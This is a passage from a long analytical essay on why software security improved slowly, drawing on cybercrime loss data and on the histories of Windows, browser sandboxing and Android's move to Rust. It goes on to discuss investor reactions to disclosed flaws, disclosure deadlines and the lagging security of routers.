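Together they total $518 million, or 2.5 percent of all reported losses. Including the $1.3 billion lost to breaches of individuals' personal data would raise the share to about 9 percent. Many of these crimes begin with a password or a phone call, so software flaws caused a smaller share than these figures suggest.

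These figures are far too low in other respects. The FBI warns that its ransomware total usually omits lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and that some victims report no loss at all. In Verizon's sample, 31 percent of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was about $140,000. If the same share of the 3,611 victims who complained to the FBI had each paid that amount, ransoms alone would have cost them about $157 million, five times the recorded total. CyberScoop also notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime.

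### Totals and rates

Totals can also rise simply because people use more technology. Take an imaginary type of device whose sales grow quickly:

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in use | 10 million | 50 million |
| Devices that attackers break into during the year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Owner's risk during the year | 1% | 0.6% |

The number of victims triples, but each owner's risk falls by 40 percent. Someone who saw only the number of victims would conclude that the device had become less secure.

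Payment fraud followed a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson and eight colleagues repeated in 2019 a study they had first published in 2012, and found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a proportion of all payments. As an invented example, if fraud rose from $1 billion to $2.1 billion while payments rose from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion, the loss on every $100 spent would fall from 10 cents to about 9.5 cents.

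Growth in online activity can't fully explain the rise in losses reported to the FBI. To keep pace with those losses, online activity would have had to grow by 26 percent in 2025 and twentyfold in ten years. Almost no ordinary measure of it, such as online sales or the number of users, grew that fast. Either people became more willing to report crimes or the risk of losing money to a scammer rose, and probably both.

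Surveys avoid some of the reporting problem, because researchers ask a sample of the population instead of waiting for complaints. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) uses US surveys of identity theft and adds up victims' direct losses, lost time and health costs. The cost per victim fell from about $1,110 in 2008 to about $245 in 2016 and 2018. With 23.9 million victims in 2021, the national cost that year was still more than $7 billion. Unrecovered losses had made up much of the earlier cost, so the drop may be due more to how banks treat their customers than to better software.

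Undetected attacks can bias the trend in either direction. Charrier and colleagues warn that attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits, which would make browsers look safer than they are. Google's count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks, such as routers and firewalls, is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. A suitable denominator is even harder to find for counts of exploited flaws than for fraud. Nobody knows how many products were in use, how many people each zero-day affected, or how many attacks involved the same one.

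### Did society keep the losses bearable?

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in the abstract of *Cybersecurity is not very important* that the world is doing remarkably well and has not suffered any of the giant digital catastrophes that people kept predicting. Schneier quotes the abstract in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*. Odlyzko credits this to methods adapted from the physical world, an approach he calls "chewing gum and baling wire".

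In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko developed the argument roughly as follows:

1. Experts have known for decades how to prevent most of the damaging attacks, with measures such as backups, two-factor logins and basic training.
2. Organisations often did not take these measures, because security mattered less to them than other things.
3. Companies and the police nevertheless kept crime within bounds, and spent more on security as crime moved online.
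4. Society should therefore put more effort into recovering from failures, whatever their cause, and should not expect to rebuild its systems from the ground up.

The 2019 study gives this view some numerical support. Anderson and colleagues estimated that tax and welfare fraud, much of which now takes place online, cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars or euros a year. Payment fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars, and crimes that computers made possible cost only tens of cents. Between 2012 and 2019, phones replaced PCs as the device most consumers used, Android replaced Windows, and many services moved to the cloud. But Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary of the study, describes the overall pattern of crime as largely unchanged. If crime hardly changed when people moved to newer devices, its cost may depend only weakly on how secure the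 devices are.

Defending against these crimes was expensive, though. Clayton (2020), one of the study's co-authors, put the cost of defence in the original 2012 study at about $100 per person, against 10 cents for the new computer crimes. The 2019 study recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. The defences weren't necessarily wasteful, since losses might have been much higher without them. But counting only the losses leaves out most of the cost of insecure software, and customers pay much of that cost, as Schneier had argued.

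Odlyzko's argument supports the claim that the delay was acceptable much better than the claim that markets corrected the flaws. In the interview he said that people know how to eliminate buffer overflows "but we have not done so". In his account, the flaws remained but losses stayed bearable because banks, backups and police limited the damage. He credits sandboxing and disciplined coding with substantial progress, but mostly in reliability.

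The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a giant digital catastrophe had an 11 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 25 years without one. The record is enough to rule out very frequent catastrophes, but not to distinguish an annual risk of 5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Odlyzko expects a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" at some point, which is why he stresses recovery. His argument also depends on attackers having limited skill and being mostly interested in money, and AI may be making them more skilled.

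### Displacement to weaker products

A less reassuring explanation is that as phones and browsers became harder to break into, attackers turned to products that had improved less. This would explain why harm persisted even though the best products became safer.

Suppose a criminal gang can break into a company through an employee's browser for $50,000 or through the VPN gateway for $60,000. It chooses the browser. The browser's developers then improve its security until an attack costs $1 million, so the gang switches to the gateway. Attacking the browser now costs twenty times as much, but the company is barely safer because breaking in costs the gang only $10,000 more.

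Attackers can't always get what they want by switching to a less secure product. A spy who wants the messages on a journalist's phone can't get them from a firewall, so a more secure phone protects the journalist even if the spy finds other victims. Some attackers will also give up if every alternative takes more money or effort, or yields less.

Several findings fit this explanation. Browsers made up less than a tenth of the zero-days Google counted in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, while the yearly total stayed in the same range. The browser sandbox escapes Google found in 2025 all went through the operating system or hardware components rather than a general weakness in the sandbox itself. Memory errors accounted for about 35 percent of the exploited zero-days, compared with Google's 2024 estimate of 75 percent, though the two figures may rest on different methods. In business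 products, attackers could often use simpler mistakes, such as failing to check a user's input or permissions. Charrier and colleagues describe these as basic failures that proper standards could fix.

Verizon's data show the same pattern. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22 percent of the targets in breaches that began with a vulnerability, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for such equipment, reports that in the 2026 edition the share of breaches involving network devices rose from 1.5 to 5 percent, while the share involving users' own devices fell from 8 to just under 5 percent. Part of that change came from Verizon reclassifying some remote-access cases.

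Other evidence fits less well. Between 2024 and 2025, zero-days rose from 36 to 43 in business products and from 42 to 47 in consumer products, so the balance between the two shifted very little. Zero-days in phones fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025, so there was no steady decline. Google's explanation is that several attacks now required chains of three or more flaws, which plausibly inflated the count, as sandboxing had for Chrome.

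Attackers' apparent targets also depend on who keeps the records. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, software for running websites was the largest category, with a third of all newly exploited flaws, while network edge devices had almost 14 percent. Garrity links earlier growth in the website software category to companies that had begun issuing many more CVE numbers for WordPress plug-ins.

Still, displacement explains more of the evidence than the alternatives do. Attackers would have had no reason to move from browsers to firewalls if all software had improved at a similar rate, and they could have kept using browser flaws if nothing had improved. Displacement also conflicts with Hahn and Layne-Farrar's prediction that large customers would get secure products before consumers did. Consumers' up-to-date phones are now among the best-defended computers ever sold, while attackers get into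 their employers' systems through security appliances.

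## Case histories: how long three corrections took

Phones, browsers and PCs became harder to attack than firewalls because their makers eventually dealt with whole classes of flaw. The total correction lag does not show what held them up, so it helps to divide it into four stages:

1. Recognition lasts from the first published description of a class of flaw to the first attack that uses it to cause widespread harm.
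2. Finding a reason lasts from that attack until the maker of a product commits itself to a general solution.
3. Building a remedy lasts until the maker releases one.
4. Replacement lasts until at least half of the products in use have the remedy.

Windows, web browsers and Android went through these stages at very different speeds. Some of the dates are judgement calls. The stages can also overlap, since a remedy may exist before a company has any reason to use it.

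### Buffer overflows before Windows had to deal with them

James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force. One of its examples was an operating system that copied data for its users without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system with new instructions and "seize control of the machine" (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Buffer Overflows and History*, 2008). BRG's *Nervous System* calls this the first published account of the threat.

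At least one system of that period already resisted such attacks. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at Multics, an operating system for large shared computers, and found essentially no buffer overflows in its published security history. Its programmers used PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length, and its hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. Multics had far fewer users than Windows, so fewer people were looking for its flaws. But Karger and Schell had broken into it for the Air Force in the 1970s, and they were frank about its other weaknesses.

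The industry then lost much of this protection. According to Karger and Schell, the developers of personal computers wrongly concluded that a machine with one user needed less security. The Air Force stopped its computer security research in August 1976, although Karger and Schell describe the work as successful and cheap.

In 1988 a student, Robert T. Morris, released a program that spread across the internet, partly by exploiting a buffer overflow. HCW's *Buffer Overflows* notes that Morris became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. After that, nobody working on computer security could treat buffer overflows as a theoretical problem, a recognition that had taken 16 years.

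A general defence for existing C programs took another ten years. *Buffer Overflows and History* partly attributes the delay to secrecy, and argues that compilers and operating systems gained defences because a writer called Aleph One had openly discussed the overflow technique. One such defence, StackGuard, appeared in 1998. It added a check that stopped a C program when an overflow had tampered with the address of its next instructions. Soon afterwards, its developers, Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, surveyed the available defences in *Buffer Overflows* and called the flaw the "vulnerability of the decade".

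Microsoft still had no company-wide programme against such flaws when Code Red arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* describes how a 2 a.m. phone call on 13 July 2001 woke Steve Lipner, the company's head of security response, with the news. He appears to be the Steven Lipner who signed the Air Force panel's letter in 1972. If so, Microsoft employed someone who had known about the danger for 29 years, which suggests that the company did not lack knowledge of it.

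### What prompted the Gates memo

In September 2001 a second worm, Nimda, followed Code Red. Four months later, Bill Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority. The people involved have given several reasons for the decision.

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, gives an engineer's account of these events in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In 2001 he was on a small team that helped other developers secure their features, but there were too many developers for this to work, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*. The worms led some customers to reconsider using Microsoft's web server. In October the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet services, found such serious bugs that it paused development to train its staff and look for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities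 to Gates and left him a copy of the book, which Gates had read by the following Monday. A few days later Mundie proposed the wider programme that became Trustworthy Computing.

Mundie put more weight on customers. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published in February, he described growing demands for better security from inside and outside the company. After the worms and the terrorist attacks of 11 September, customers told Microsoft that their priorities had changed. In a speech the same month (Microsoft, *RSA 2002 Conference*, 2002), Mundie called this "a palpable change in the psyche of the using community".

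However, the work began before the worms. In the speech of November 2002, Mundie said that the initiative had been in development for more than a year before its first public presentation in November 2001. Microsoft decided in May 2001, two months before Code Red, to hold the conference where that presentation took place. Mundie was concerned then that people who did not trust computers would not put them into every part of their lives.

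In the memo, which The Register printed in full, Gates began with the need for customers to trust .NET, but also gave the terrorist attacks and the year's viruses as reasons.

All three spoke for Microsoft, Howard twenty years later, so their accounts probably flatter the company. But the accounts are compatible. Microsoft was already worried about future sales, and the attacks of 2001 made a slow project urgent.

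An outside report supports the claim about customers. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) said that a senior analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, had recommended considering alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft responded with internal reviews and conference calls to key customers. It had strong competitors in web servers, including the free Apache server, so customers could leave more easily than they could abandon Windows on their desktops. This pressure from customers is market correction in the narrow sense, but the terrorist attacks had nothing to do with the software market.

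### From the memo to protected PCs

The memo did not make existing copies of Windows safer. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached 90 percent of vulnerable servers within ten minutes, according to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. Another worm, Blaster, followed that summer.

Microsoft's main response for PCs was Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP. Todd Wanke, who ran the project, said in an interview for *Programming Windows*, a series on the website Thurrott, that the first plan was just to turn on the firewall and ship the update, which he expected to take about three months. It took over a year, because tests showed that even the firewall caused problems for other programs and because executives decided to address more of the weaknesses. Bekker (2004), in *Windows XP SP2 Released to Manufacturing*, reports that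 the service pack took nearly two years in all and that Microsoft had meant to deliver it in 2003. Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* adds that the company pulled many of its best programmers off other projects to finish it.

Microsoft announced the finished version of Windows XP Service Pack 2 on 6 August 2004 (Microsoft, 2004). It included data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running data as instructions, as the Multics hardware had done some thirty years earlier. That year Microsoft also made its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security checks for every phase of product development, mandatory across the company.

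Consumers got the update quickly. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004) reports that Microsoft distributed 106 million copies in two months, enough for about 40 percent of XP users. By mid-2005 it had distributed 218 million copies, compared with 371 million installations of XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005). That is 59 percent, so distribution probably reached half of XP installations within a year of release. The percentage is approximate because a company could install one download on many machines, and some people who received a CD may never have used it.

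Businesses were much slower. Some of the new settings broke dozens of applications, and Microsoft had let organisations block the automatic download for 240 days. CRN's *Business Adoption Of Windows XP SP2 Still Low* describes a survey of 136,000 PCs at 251 North American companies that found the update on 24 percent of the XP machines and 9 percent of all the PCs. Many of the others ran older versions of Windows that could not use it. BetaNews' *Businesses Slow to Adopt XP SP2* (2005) reports that, in the same survey, 40 percent of the companies using XP had actively avoided the update, 7 percent had actively accepted it, and most of the rest had no policy.

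For XP, replacement ended in 2005, but that date is too early for Windows as a whole. Data execution prevention also relied on a processor feature that Intel was only just beginning to offer in new PCs in the autumn of 2004. If people replaced a fifth of all PCs each year, it would have taken until about 2007 for half of them to have such a processor.

### Browsers after Internet Explorer 6

The design flaw in early browsers was that each ran as a single program with all of the user's privileges. In 1996 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented Janus, a sandbox for the helper programs that browsers used to open downloaded files. That is a reasonable date for the first description, though the principle of giving a program only the privileges it needs is much older. Widespread harm came in 2001, when the Nimda worm spread partly through web pages that infected visitors'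 computers.

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, when the company had almost won the browser market. The next major version came more than five years later, which fits Ross Anderson's argument that a firm has less need to improve its product once it has won its market. Microsoft announced Internet Explorer 7 in February 2005, three months after the release of Firefox 1.0, so competition may have been as much a reason for it as security. In April, BetaNews still listed it as a coming product that would require Service Pack 2. That service pack strengthened the old browser but did not divide it into parts with different privileges.

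Microsoft released Internet Explorer 7 in October 2006. On Windows Vista it ran in a partial sandbox, which stopped a hijacked browser from changing most of the user's files but not from reading them. Google launched Chrome in September 2008 with a stronger sandbox and silent updates. Chrome's launch is the better date for the remedy because it combined both features, though Microsoft had shipped part of the solution earlier.

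Chrome's rivals adopted sandboxing and automatic updates at different times. Apple put Safari's web pages in a sandbox in 2011. Microsoft began to upgrade Internet Explorer automatically in January 2012, and Mozilla gave Firefox background updates later that year. Mozilla added a sandbox to Firefox in stages in 2016 and 2017, at least eight years after Chrome had one. Mozilla had to split a browser with many years of code and add-ons into separate processes, whereas Google had designed Chrome that way from the start.

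Most people were probably using a browser with some kind of sandbox by about 2012, when Chrome was overtaking Internet Explorer as the most popular browser. This estimate could easily be wrong by a year or two. Some users took much longer. Microsoft was still campaigning in 2011 for people to give up Internet Explorer 6.

### Android and the wait for Rust

The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, twenty years after the Morris worm. Its lower layers were written in C and C++, while most apps used Java, which is memory-safe. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) explains that Java and the similar language Kotlin were not an option for the lower layers, which need direct control of the hardware and predictable speed.

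Rust offered both control and safety. *Announcing Rust 1.0* (Rust Core Team, 2015) presented the first stable version on 15 May 2015. Unlike Java, Rust needed no garbage collector, a component that finds and frees unused memory while a program runs. Programmers could therefore replace a C library with a Rust one without rebuilding the software around it.

Google announced on 6 April 2021 that programmers could use Rust to develop the Android operating system itself. It had been working on this for 18 months, so the work began around October 2019. Google explained in a later post that it did this because memory-safety flaws were becoming more costly and complex to deal with.

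According to the 2021 announcement, tools were finding bugs faster than developers could fix them, and often only a handful of people could write and review a fix for complicated C and C++ code. Each additional sandbox also slowed the phone down. Google had to deal with these problems itself, which gave it a reason to act.

The announcement also ruled out rewriting Android's existing C and C++. There were tens of millions of lines, and Google judged that this was not feasible even with every engineer on the team. The share of memory-safe code would have to grow gradually as developers wrote new code. By Vander Stoep's figures, Google's own developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++ to Android in the first nine months of 2025. Memory-safety flaws fell below a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities that year. But most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, and Vander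 Stoep expects C and C++ to persist. The replacement is therefore unfinished, and the time counted so far is a minimum.

### Adding up the years

| Stage | Windows | Browsers | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1972–1988: 16 years | 1996–2001: 5 years | 1972–1988: 16 years |
| Finding a reason | 1988–2002: 14 years | 2001–2005: 4 years | 1988–2019: 31 years |
| Building a remedy | 2002–2004: 2 years | 2005–2008: 3 years | 2019–2021: 2 years |
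| Replacement | 2004–2005: 1 year | 2008–2012: 4 years | 2021–2025: 4 years so far |
| Total | 33 years | 16 years | at least 53 years |

Once a company had committed to a fix, it or a competitor produced one within two or three years. For Windows and Android, about nine-tenths of the delay came before that commitment. This suggests that the companies could have fixed the problem decades earlier if they had wanted to.

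That conclusion is too strong, because part of the time in the second row was spent waiting for usable technology. Rust 1.0 was released 27 years into the 31 that passed before Google began adding Rust to Android, and StackGuard appeared ten years into Microsoft's 14. Multics shows that protection was technically possible in the 1970s, but its protection depended on a different language and special hardware. The industry had since written an enormous amount of C for machines that worked differently.

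On the other hand, how soon a technology arrives depends partly on who will pay for it. Academics built StackGuard, and Rust was developed at Mozilla, which had limited money. If Microsoft or the phone makers had wanted such tools in 1990, they could have paid for them. Karger and Schell point out that the processors in ordinary PCs already had features that could stop data from running as instructions, but many operating systems did not use them until shortly before 2002. The chronologies cannot show how much earlier the remedies would have come if someone had been willing to pay.

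### When to start the clock

The totals depend heavily on the starting date. The table below treats StackGuard as the first practical remedy in the Windows case, Chrome in the browser case and Rust 1.0 in the Android case.

| Starting point | Windows, to 2005 | Browsers, to 2012 | Android, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 33 years | 16 years | at least 53 years |
| First widespread harm | 17 years | 11 years | at least 37 years |
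| First practical remedy | 7 years | 4 years | at least 10 years |

If markets are supposed to correct flaws, they should also produce the means of correcting them. The time a correction took should therefore include the years when nobody paid for the remedy to be invented. Defenders of the market will count only from its invention, since companies could not have installed it earlier.

A critic will measure the delay from the first description, in 1972, which has the opposite problem. Few people used computers then, almost none of the machines were connected, and neither Windows nor Android existed, so the count includes years when there was no product to fix. Measured from product launch, the delay was 20 years for Windows (1985), 17 for Internet Explorer (1995) and at least 17 for Android (2008). These figures are much closer together than the totals, though three cases are too few to establish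 a rule.

The correction lag starts with public understanding, so 1988 is a better starting date for buffer overflows than 1972. The 1972 Air Force report could inform specialists, but the Morris worm of 1988 made the danger plain to everyone who ran a computer on the internet. Counting from 1988, Windows took 17 years. For Android, the fairer starting date is its launch, which was Google's first chance to choose safer methods. Delays of one to two decades are therefore a reasonable reading of these cases.

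Mundie's forecast in February 2002 was shorter. He expected the industry to need another five to ten years to make systems as trustworthy as customers needed. The dates for PCs and browsers fit that forecast fairly well, but he was counting from just after the largest software company had committed itself to that goal, when most of the delay was already over.

The end dates are also lenient, because "protected" here means only that a general defence was in place. In 2023, attackers used the WebP flaw against phones that had several such defences.

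### Flaws with no end date

All three cases are at least partial successes. Windows, the major browsers and Android belong to rich companies that can send updates to their users, so they are among the products most likely to improve. A flaw that nobody has corrected has no end date, so it cannot be included in a table of completed lags.

Suppose people learned about ten classes of flaw 40 years ago. Companies corrected four of them, after 10, 15, 20 and 35 years, and the other six remain. The average delay for the four corrected classes is 20 years, but the median for all ten is more than 40 years, because most are still uncorrected. Someone who studied only the corrected classes would understate the typical delay by at least half.

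In the 1970s, Karger and Schell tested whether an attacker could plant a trap door (a hidden way in) in software before its maker delivered it. They put one into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell, the manufacturer, unknowingly shipped it to a computer at the Pentagon. They left a hint in their 1974 report, but nobody found the trap door until about a year later. In 2024, someone planted a trap door in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. It reached test versions of several of those systems before an engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slow.

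Multics also shows that a correction can seem complete when it isn't. Its users had good protection against buffer overflows in the 1970s, and a study that ended in 1980 might have recorded a success. But personal computer makers did not adopt the protection, so it was of little use to their customers over the next twenty years.

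## What drove the improvements: comparisons and statistical tests

Dates alone do not show why Windows, browsers and Android improved, because possible causes overlapped. In 2001, for example, Microsoft faced worms and angry customers and had a new platform to sell, all within a few months. Six forces could plausibly have caused the improvements, and each should have left a different pattern in the evidence.

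| Possible driver | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Buyers choosing safer products | Sellers of insecure products lose sales, and firms with strong rivals improve first |
| Platform owners protecting revenue and reputation | Products improve even if users pay nothing or cannot leave, as long as the owner keeps earning from them |
| Attackers making harm visible | Improvements follow conspicuous attacks, while quiet spying changes little |
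| Researchers publishing flaws | Vendors fix the flaws that outsiders report, and the products that outsiders study improve most |
| Public research money | Remedies exist for years before companies adopt them |
| Law | Changes cluster around the dates when legal duties begin, even at firms with little else to lose |

These forces can also work through one another. A worm may drive buyers away, for instance, or embarrass a platform owner.

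### Whether investors punish insecure software

If insecurity costs a vendor customers, its share price should fall when someone announces a flaw in its product. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, tested this with an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some news with the price that the wider market's movement would predict. They write the vendor's cost as

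cost of the patch + *λ* × (users' losses),

where *λ* is the fraction of users' losses that comes back to the vendor through lost sales or a damaged reputation. In the earlier example of a $10 million fix, this fraction was 10 percent.

The sample covers 146 announcements about 18 companies over more than five years. On the day of an announcement, the vendor lost an average of 0.63 percent of its market value, or $860 million. These figures imply an average company value of about $137 billion, so the dollar amount mostly reflects very large companies such as Microsoft.

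The average announcement cost shareholders more than eight times the $100 million that Microsoft spent on its review of Windows, which at face value is a strong incentive. But many shares move by more than 0.63 percent on an ordinary day, so managers could hardly have noticed the effect of any single flaw. Telang and Wattal also took many of their cases from newspapers, which tend to report the worst flaws.

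Investors seem to have cared about both the flaw and how the vendor handled the news. Vendors lost 0.8 percentage points more when they had no patch ready. A company can avoid that extra loss by writing safer code, or by persuading whoever finds a flaw to keep quiet until the patch is ready. Telang and Wattal thought this helped explain why vendors wanted legal limits on disclosure.

*Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) found a smaller effect for flaws from 2006 to 2023 in the products of 66 software companies. The vendors lost between 0.22 and 0.27 percent over three days, less than half of the earlier figure. The effect may be smaller because investors have become used to flaws, but the studies also chose their cases differently. The newer one used the US government's list of exploited flaws and the advisories of a programme that buys vulnerabilities.

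Ottonello and Rizzo also looked at the vendors' customers. In the quarter after a flaw became public, exposed customers suffered more attacks through software flaws, but not significantly more attacks of other kinds. Their share prices did not react in the first three days, but fell by 0.6 to 0.8 percent over the next quarter. Ottonello and Rizzo think investors were slow to work out which companies used the flawed product.

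These figures allow a rough estimate of *λ*. Suppose a vendor is worth $10 billion and has 58 customers, the average number in the data, each worth $1 billion. A flaw costs the vendor's shareholders about $25 million and the customers' shareholders about $400 million, so the vendor bears about 6 percent of the total. In the earlier example, the fix was worthwhile for the vendor only if it bore more than 20 percent. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because the company sizes are invented and the customers' losses cover a whole quarter in which at least one flaw appeared. Still, it suggests that Schneier was right about externalities, and that share prices gave vendors some reason to improve but not nearly enough.

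### Whether rivals make a difference

Users have sometimes abandoned a product because it was insecure. Telang and Wattal cite a Wall Street Journal report from November 2004 that Internet Explorer was losing users to Firefox because of its many flaws. Nearly eight million people had downloaded Firefox since September. Competitors have also taken advantage of flaws, as when one security company published a flaw in a rival's firewall on the day the rival usually held its annual conference for US investors.

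Buyers can also get better security without rewarding better code. According to *Economics*, people who paid more for a Mac in the 2000s and 2010s got a safer laptop largely because most malware writers targeted the more numerous Windows machines.

More competition does not necessarily mean more security. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, models browser makers that give their product away and earn money from users' web searches. Each firm chooses a level of security *s*, and users who are willing to switch favour the safer browsers. If there are *n* firms, the level each one chooses is

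*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*],

where *B* is the share of users who will never switch, *a* is the revenue from each user, and *φ* reflects the cost of security. A monopolist chooses zero, because it has no users to win. Security is highest with two firms. With ten it is 40 percent lower, because each firm has less to gain from an improvement. If half of all users never switch, security is 29 percent lower than if everyone might.

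Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors released patches faster when the market was more concentrated, but this advantage shrank when the vendor was very dominant. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018.

This moderately supports the narrow kind of market correction, at least among a few strong rivals. However, the model assumes that users can judge security, and under the lemons theory they cannot. Browser makers were also automating updates and adding sandboxes during those years, so market structure was not the only thing that changed.

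Pressure to patch can even come from companies that do not compete for the same customers. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that several vendors shared. A vendor's patching time depended on both rivals with the same flaw and affected vendors in other markets. A likely reason is that the first vendor to publish a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, which leaves the others exposed.

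### Whether disclosure speeds up repair

Anderson's textbook cites research by Ashish Arora and others as evidence that public disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster. Attacks rose at first, but the number of reported vulnerabilities later declined.

One of these studies, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, has public data, and a reanalysis shows how fragile such results can be. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) fitted a statistical model that adjusts for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch than public ones. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, public flaws went unpatched for longer, but that comparison is unfair because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first.

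This conclusion appears to misinterpret the sign of the coefficient. In a model of this type, a positive coefficient normally means the patch arrives sooner, and the average effect of private reporting was positive. The other results make sense only on this reading, since severe flaws have a positive coefficient and small vendors a negative one. On this reading, the printed coefficients imply that private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003, for a flaw of average severity. The model also fits the data poorly. The original study may still be right, but the reanalysis does not support it.

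Publishing a working attack is harsher than announcing a flaw, and it may not help. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an industry study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities. When someone published exploit code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start, and companies did not treat fixing the flaw as more urgent.

### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

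Google's Project Zero reports a flaw privately to the vendor and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details, although it may allow 14 more days when a patch is nearly ready.

Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade before the deadline, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch by July 2025. It also reports that one vendor became 40 percent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

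The timing of repairs suggests that vendors work towards the 90-day deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists 12 Windows flaws that the team reported between July and December 2025, and Microsoft fixed all of them 75 to 103 days after they were reported. Microsoft's monthly release schedule explains some of the clustering, but it would not by itself put all the fixes so close to day 90.

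However, the deadline has not made repairs steadily faster. The first three rows of the table come from Schoen (2022), and the other two are calculated from Project Zero's public lists.

| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Fixed flaws | Average days to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| January to July 2026 | 38 | 51 |

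Even the early decline came mostly from a miscellaneous group of smaller vendors and projects, which accounted for about two-thirds of it but had only 14 fixed flaws in 2021. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average fell only from 68 to 59 days. A change in which vendors received reports does not explain the overall decline, because the 2021 average would still have been 53 days if the mix of vendors had stayed as it was in 2019.

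The latest average leaves out unfixed flaws. According to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, five of the flaws it reported between January and July 2026 were still open on 3 November, all of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Including the time they had already been open raises the average to at least 68 days. The deadline therefore seems to have ended the worst delays but not to have kept shortening the typical one.

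Project Zero's figures probably overstate how fast vendors repair flaws in general. Schoen notes that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports because the threat of publication is real. The team has also heard that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other repairs. Since July 2025, the team has increased the pressure by naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report (Willis 2025).

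Developers do not need a profit motive to fix flaws quickly. Between 2019 and 2021, Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a reported flaw, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. In spring 2026, FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, dealt with each of four reports within four days. Projects that mainly publish source code have less to test and deliver than a phone maker does, but the figures still indicate that commercial pressure is not the only thing that gets flaws fixed.

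### Why routers did not follow

Makers of home routers and other connected devices had access to the same research, compilers and defences as makers of phones and browsers. If knowledge and time were enough to improve security, these devices should have improved as well.

*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) examined devices that run Linux, because their makers can't easily blame the hardware or operating system for missing defences. The researchers checked the firmware, or built-in software, of more than 10,000 devices and found that most of the standard defences against memory errors were absent. They also cite a study of 28 popular home routers in which stack canaries were extremely rare. Stack canaries are the kind of check that StackGuard introduced in 1998, and compilers can add them automatically.

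Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* summarises a study by the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL) of 15 years of firmware from Asus, Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and four other makers. None of the makers showed a positive trend over time, and on average an update was more likely to remove a defence than to add one. In Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward*, the lab's lead engineer, Parker Thompson, guessed that this happens when a programmer adds a useful library, finds that it won't build with a defence switched on, and switches the defence off. Nobody notices, he suggested, because the maker does not test for the defence before release.

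These studies count defences, so they do not show how often attackers broke into the devices. Their results still contrast sharply with the history of Windows, where half of XP users had received data execution prevention within about a year of its release.

Four differences might explain why phones and browsers did better. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Product | A few large owners | Maker can update it directly | Maker has ample profits | Experts often examine it | Improvement |
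|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Firefox | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Large, but later |
| iPhone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Firewalls and VPN gateways | Partly | Seldom | Often | Less often | Small |
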